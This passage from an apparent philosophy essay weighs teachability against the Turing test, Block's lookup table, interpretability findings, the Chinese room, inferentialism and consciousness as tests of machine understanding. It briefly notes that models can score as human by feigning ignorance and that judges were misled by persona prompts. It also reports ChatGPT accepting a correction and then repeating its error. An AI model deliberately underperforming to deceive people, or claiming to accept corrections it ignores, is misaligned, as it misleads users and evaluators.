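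No answer key exists for questions about what would have happened if history had gone differently, so nobody could train a model on them by rewarding correct answers. Textbooks contain a few such speculations, which a model can repeat, but a tester can keep changing the details until none of them fits. The tester can then check whether the model's answer agrees with the explanation it has already given. If a model says Caesar crossed the Rubicon because he feared prosecution, and then says a trustworthy promise of immunity would have changed nothing, it doesn't have an explanation of the crossing, even if historians would accept either statement by itself.

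## How does teachability compare with other criteria for understanding?

Many people would doubt that a machine understood anything even if it took corrections well, applied them to new cases and gave consistent answers about Caesar. Some would want to know whether it could pass for a person in conversation, and others how it works inside. Philosophers have also asked whether a machine's words mean anything to it, whether it can give reasons for what it says, and whether it experiences anything.

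### Passing for a person

In Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the machine. The machine tries to mislead the judge, while the person tries to help. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he claimed only that success would be good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence like ours, not that every intelligent thing would succeed.

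Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this three-party version in 2025 with students and people recruited online. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. In a later version with fifteen-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

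GPT-4.5 scored 73% with the persona and 36% without it, which is a good reason to doubt that the test measures understanding. The model had the same weights both times, so it can't have understood twice as much physics or poetry with the persona. Judges also tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a model could improve its score by seeming to know less. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

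Bergen also thought that models could seem human but were less able to work out what that would take. This may already be out of date. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players got, and had it write its own instructions. It then played 36 games in Finnish. The judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Colloquial Finnish misled them most, because they took it as a sign of a human. But Segersven and Henttonen count a model as passing if judges don't do significantly better than chance, which is easy to meet with so few games. The results are also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong.

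The choice of judge matters. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes credulous judges, who chat and notice nothing odd, from incredulous ones, who probe for particular abilities. He thinks current models pass with credulous judges and fail with incredulous ones, and lists 18 requirements that an incredulous judge might set for a machine, such as making its own plans, remembering what it has been told and caring about truth. Parts of the list are out of date. For example, he quotes a 2023 article that says ChatGPT has no memory of past conversations, though he accepts that some newer models may have one.

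Rapaport also argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a machine to be intelligent. He draws on Proudfoot, who reads Turing as holding that intelligence depends partly on observers' responses. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. One might say that a machine is intelligent if it seems so to an ordinary judge under the conditions of the imitation game, just as a tomato is red if it looks red to ordinary people in good light.

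This view needs strict conditions, because Clever Hans seemed to thousands of people to be doing arithmetic. Most of them were watching a performance, whereas a judge in Turing's game can ask anything and is trying to catch the machine out. Pfungst questioned Hans as such a judge would, and Hans failed. The test therefore depends heavily on how the judge asks questions, and a teacher who corrects a mistake and watches what happens next is questioning well.

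Turing described a version of the imitation game without the human player, which he compared to an oral exam used to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. If the examiner then explained something about metre and asked about a new line, the exam would become a test of teachability.

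The Turing test can cover more subjects than a lesson. The judge can ask about sonnets, chess and the weather, and so expose a machine that can be taught mechanics but does badly in every other subject. But a machine that admits to being a machine fails the test, however much it understands. A test of teachability avoids this problem because the teacher has no reason to care whether the pupil seems human.

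### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test of a fixed length without any intelligence of its own. It works like this:

1. Choose a length, such as an hour of typing. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour.
2. A team of people lists every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible.
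3. When the judge types A, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with A and types the next remark in it, B.
4. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C, and so on.

As quoted in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Block imagined a "very large and clever team" with a very large grant. He thought any intelligence in the machine's answers was the team's, and that the machine was about as intelligent as a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

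Suppose the hour is a physics lesson. The list includes a conversation in which the pupil treats the sliding wedge as fixed, is told that it moves too, and then solves the problem of the ladder on the trolley correctly. In another, the teacher raises a bad objection and the pupil explains what is wrong with it. The list also includes lessons in languages that the teacher makes up on the spot, because the team has listed everything anyone could type in an hour. The machine seems to learn in all these conversations, but the only thing that changes inside it is its place in the list.

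The safeguards of a fair teachability test don't rule out Block's machine either. If testers give identical copies of the machine different lessons, the copies will follow different conversations in the list and answer differently. If the teacher comes back a week later to check retention, a longer list can include the second meeting as a continuation of the first. So for any teachability test of a fixed length, some possible machine of Block's kind would pass it.

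Nobody could build such a machine. If the teacher can choose among 100 things at each of 60 steps, the team needs 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, branches, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. By comparison, a language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights holds about 10¹² bits. Turing's defenders can therefore say that his test was meant for machines that could exist, and people who test for teachability can say the same about theirs.

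That is good enough in practice, but relying on it means accepting Block's point that passing the test is different from having the capacity. Block's machine doesn't take in explanations, and no case is new to it, because the team prepared them all. Turing would presumably have called this a gross form of cheating, but a teacher who saw only the answers couldn't detect it.

Some critics think that language models approximate Block's machine with fewer stored answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the suggestion that they memorise a huge number of answers and use shallow rules of thumb to extend them to new questions. Memory can't be the whole explanation because, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12. But rules of thumb might explain a good deal, and one way to find out is to examine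 the models' internal workings.

### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence.

At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. A model's activity at each stage of processing is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers think that certain directions in this space correspond to particular things or qualities, and that the further the point lies in one of these directions, the more strongly the model represents that thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model's activity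 moved in that direction for photographs of the bridge and for mentions of it in several languages, and the largest movements occurred only for that bridge. When the researchers set the activity in that direction to ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", which shows that the direction affects what the model writes.

At the second tier, a model connects separate things into facts. Some of these facts are fixed, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. Others change, and the main evidence that a model can track these comes from the network trained on the board game Othello. A move in Othello can turn over several of the opponent's discs at once, so the list of moves doesn't directly show the position. The network's training data contained only lists of moves, yet it gave legal moves even in games that began with an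 opening the researchers had left out.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, researchers trained a simple probe for each of the 64 squares. For a given condition, such as a disc of a certain colour, a probe of this kind calculates

score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of numbers for the network's activity, and w and b are numbers that the probe has learned. A positive score means yes and a negative score means no. Probes of this kind did badly at telling black discs from white ones. They were nearly perfect when researchers asked instead whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The researchers then altered the network's internal record of the board, and it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. So it was using the record.

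At the highest tier, a model finds a principle that connects many facts. The main example is a tiny network that uses the circle method for addition on a 113-hour clock. Beckmann and Queloz also cite findings in larger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, uses a similar rotation to track how close it is to the end of a line of text.

Only the upper two tiers involve much grasp of how things depend on one another. Recognising a bridge in many languages is useful, but it doesn't explain what holds the bridge up. The evidence is also limited. Othello is a small, closed world, and the network seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because cruder rules were enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models use shortcuts alongside better methods, so finding a good method inside a model doesn't show that the model used it for a particular answer.

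Anyone who looked inside Block's machine would see at once that it was only a list. Looking inside can also reveal some understanding in a system that nobody can teach, such as the 113-hour network. But a method formed in training stays fixed afterwards. A lesson directly tests whether a model can work out and apply a new principle while answering, which Beckmann and Queloz treat as a separate question.

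Researchers have found similar internal boards in larger and more recent language models, so they could combine the two approaches. They could tell such a model that one rule of Othello has changed, for example that discs on the edge of the board never turn over, and then read the internal board from the model's activity. If that board follows the new rule, the explanation has changed how the model represents the game and not only how it talks about it.

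### A man who learns by hand

John Searle thought no such discovery could settle the matter, because he held that running a program is never enough for understanding. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing more than he has. *Representation in large language models* describes the man as using a look-up table, as Block's machine does, but Searle meant his argument to cover every program, which would include one with an internal Othello board.

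One might hope that learning would make a difference. Suppose the room starts out giving bad answers, and the man has shelves of notebooks full of numbers. For each question he does the sums in the rule book, compares the result with a slip showing the right answer, and changes every number by the rule

new number = old number − rate × slope,

where the slope is how fast the error grows as that number increases. If a number is 0.50, its slope is 0.2 and the rate is 0.1, he crosses out 0.50 and writes 0.48. After enough slips, the answers coming out of the room are excellent.

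Searle would say that training the man in the Chinese room doesn't make him understand Chinese. The training changes his numbers, but the new ones mean no more to him than the shapes and numbers he started with. The teacher's corrections are just more slips he doesn't understand. He may not even know that the numbers have anything to do with a language. Giving him explanations in Chinese instead of the right answers wouldn't help, since he can't read those either.

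The most common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

I think the learning version of the Chinese room helps the systems reply. Suppose the teacher corrects an answer about dragon boats on Monday, and on Tuesday asks in Chinese what the mistake was. The room explains it well, but the man, if asked in English, doesn't know that anyone has mentioned boats. Whatever took in the correction wasn't the man, so we can't infer from his ignorance that the room doesn't understand, though this doesn't show that it does.

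The story also relies on our intuitions about something we can't really imagine. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word fragment. Doing one per second, the man would need more than 4,000 years.

The robot reply is that the room's words mean nothing to it because they aren't connected with anything else, and that a program controlling a robot with cameras and arms would be different. Searle replied that the man would just get more slips, some from a camera, and that some of the slips he sent out would move an arm without his knowing it. He also pointed out that this reply gives up the claim that a program alone is enough. That is true, but it isn't a problem for anyone asking about machines rather than programs.

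Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar demand of language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to impersonate one of them by finding patterns in their messages. But when the other person faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. The example has turned out to be a poor prediction, since language models are trained on plenty of advice about bears and can also process photographs. The argument still has some force for bodily experience. Segersven and Henttonen mention a Turing test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

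A tester who cares about this connection between words and things can catch a machine that has learned only how words go with other words. Suppose the tester makes up the word "vell" for anything that is both red and wet. A machine might use it correctly in sentences and then be unable to pick out the vell objects in a set of photographs. A lesson conducted entirely in words would miss this. On the other hand, contact with things doesn't take a machine very far, as the strawberry classifier shows. And people who have been blind from birth can learn optics from explanations. So a connection with perception seems to matter much more for understanding a painting than for understanding how lenses work. (Dretske would add that the connection must have shaped the system through learning.)

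### The parrot and the tie shop

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, two American philosophers, tied meaning to reasons instead. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it doesn't understand what it says. It can't tell that a red thing must be coloured, that something red all over isn't green, or that being scarlet is a reason for calling something red. For Brandom, making a claim commits the speaker to what follows from it, and other people can ask what entitles the speaker to make it.

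Sellars had shown in 1956 how much even a simple colour word involves. He imagined John, who works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. John tells a customer that a tie is green, but when a friend takes it outside, John sees that it is blue and wonders whether daylight has changed its colour. He eventually learns to say that the tie looks green in the shop but is blue. To use "green" properly, he has to know something about light, normal conditions and how things can look different from how they are. John could adjust to the new lights once someone explained their effect, without the retraining that the parrot would need.

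This criterion is the closest to teachability, because a correction is a reason to give up a claim. Current language models easily answer the questions that the parrot can't. Beckmann and Queloz note that some philosophers think this account of meaning suits language models especially well. But a model doesn't draw all the inferences it should, as the reversal curse shows.

A model can also acknowledge a correction without learning from it. Rapaport prints an email from January 2024 in which someone asked ChatGPT for an anagram of "threads". It offered "struther". When the user pointed out that "threads" has no "u", ChatGPT apologised and offered "struther" again. That was an early model, and spelling is a known weakness of systems that process word fragments, but the example still shows that testers should look at what a machine does after it agrees with a correction.

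As with art criticism, the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones. Rapaport reports that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns when translating a text about Vera T. Sós. It replied that Vera is a female name. Rapaport asks whether this explains the translation or is only another plausible piece of text. The difference may not matter much on Brandom's account, since he mainly cares whether a reason supports the claim and whether the speaker stands by it.

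Models have more trouble standing by their claims. A person who says on Monday that a bridge is safe, and on Tuesday that it isn't, owes us an explanation. A model may contradict in one conversation what it wrote in another, with no record of the first claim and nothing at stake. So I think current models largely meet the demand to know what follows from what, but I doubt that they commit themselves to anything. One could reply that the physicist who can't form new memories wouldn't remember Monday's claim either, yet could still defend what she says today.

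Asking for reasons can show that a pupil accepts each new correction without noticing that it conflicts with something she said last week. A short lesson might miss this, but it has the advantage of using new material. Millions of texts imply that red things are coloured, so a model might have picked this up much as the parrot picked up "red". It can't have read what follows from "vell", so it would have to work out for itself that a tomato stops being vell as it dries in the sun.

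### Understanding and experience

Some philosophers think a machine could do all of this and still lack something essential, because understanding is partly a kind of experience. Galen Strawson compares a Frenchman with an Englishman who knows no French as they listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds but have very different experiences, and the difference seems to be that one of them understands. Searle also tied thought to consciousness. He held that a mental state must at least be the kind of thing that could become conscious. If he is right and no machine is conscious, then no machine understands anything, and teaching won't change that.

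Critics reply that people often have the experience of understanding without understanding, or the reverse. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after being asked to explain step by step how the devices work. They had felt that they understood something when they didn't. A sleeping physicist, by contrast, still understands relativity without having any experience of understanding it.

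A more modest view is that only some subjects require experience. In Frank Jackson's 1982 example, Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. David Lewis and others replied that she gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it by sight, rather than a new fact. Either way, she understood the physics of colour before she left.

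Some evidence suggests that feeling pain adds something to understanding it, though less than one might expect. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 people who had never been able to feel pain. These people judged others' pain from their faces about as well as anyone else. But when they saw videos of injuries without the victim's reaction, they tended to underestimate how much the injuries hurt. They could feel other things, so we can learn little from the study about a machine that feels nothing.

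If understanding requires consciousness, it is hard to see how anyone could test for understanding. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that he would accept that a machine equals a brain only when it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. We normally get round this problem by assuming that other people are like us. That assumption is much weaker for a machine, and researchers have no agreed test for machine consciousness.

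Conscious experience doesn't distinguish a good student from a bad one. Someone who stares at a page of equations without following them is fully conscious, and a teacher will quickly find out that she is lost. Whether a machine has experiences does matter a great deal for whether a song can move it or someone can harm it, but teaching it won't show whether it has them.

### Four cases

Some cases meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, a student who has crammed for an optics exam by memorising past answers can't use a correction at first, because she has nothing to connect it with. After some proper lessons she probably can. So a student can be capable of learning a subject before she understands it, and the evidence that she understands it is how she does after the lessons.

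Another case is an expert system, a program built from a specialist's rules, which people write out by hand. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to recommend treatment for infections, had several hundred such rules and could show which ones it had used. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN to teach medical students, pointed out that the program didn't contain the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. A student who hears the reason will wonder whether the drug is safe during pregnancy, but MYCIN would need another rule to cover that case.

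The table assumes that Block's machine has a list long enough for the test. Cells marked "disputed" are those on which informed people disagree.

| Criterion | Crammed student | Block's machine | MYCIN | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachability | Fails at first, but can learn | Passes the test without the capacity | Accepts new rules but not explanations | Disputed: often learns from a prompt, less flexibly from fine-tuning |
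| Conversation | Passes as a person, but fails an oral exam in optics | Passes | Fails | Passes short tests with suitable instructions |
| Inner workings | Fails in optics | Fails | Disputed: has general rules but few of the reasons for them | Disputed: has some general methods and many shortcuts |
| Meaning | Passes for ordinary words | Disputed: its words may mean something only to the team | Disputed: its words may mean something only to doctors | Disputed: its link to the world is mostly through text and images |
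| Reasons | Fails in optics | Disputed: gives good reasons that other people wrote | Can cite a rule but not justify it | Disputed: knows what follows from a claim but may not be committed to it |
| Experience | Passes | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails | Disputed: no agreed test exists |
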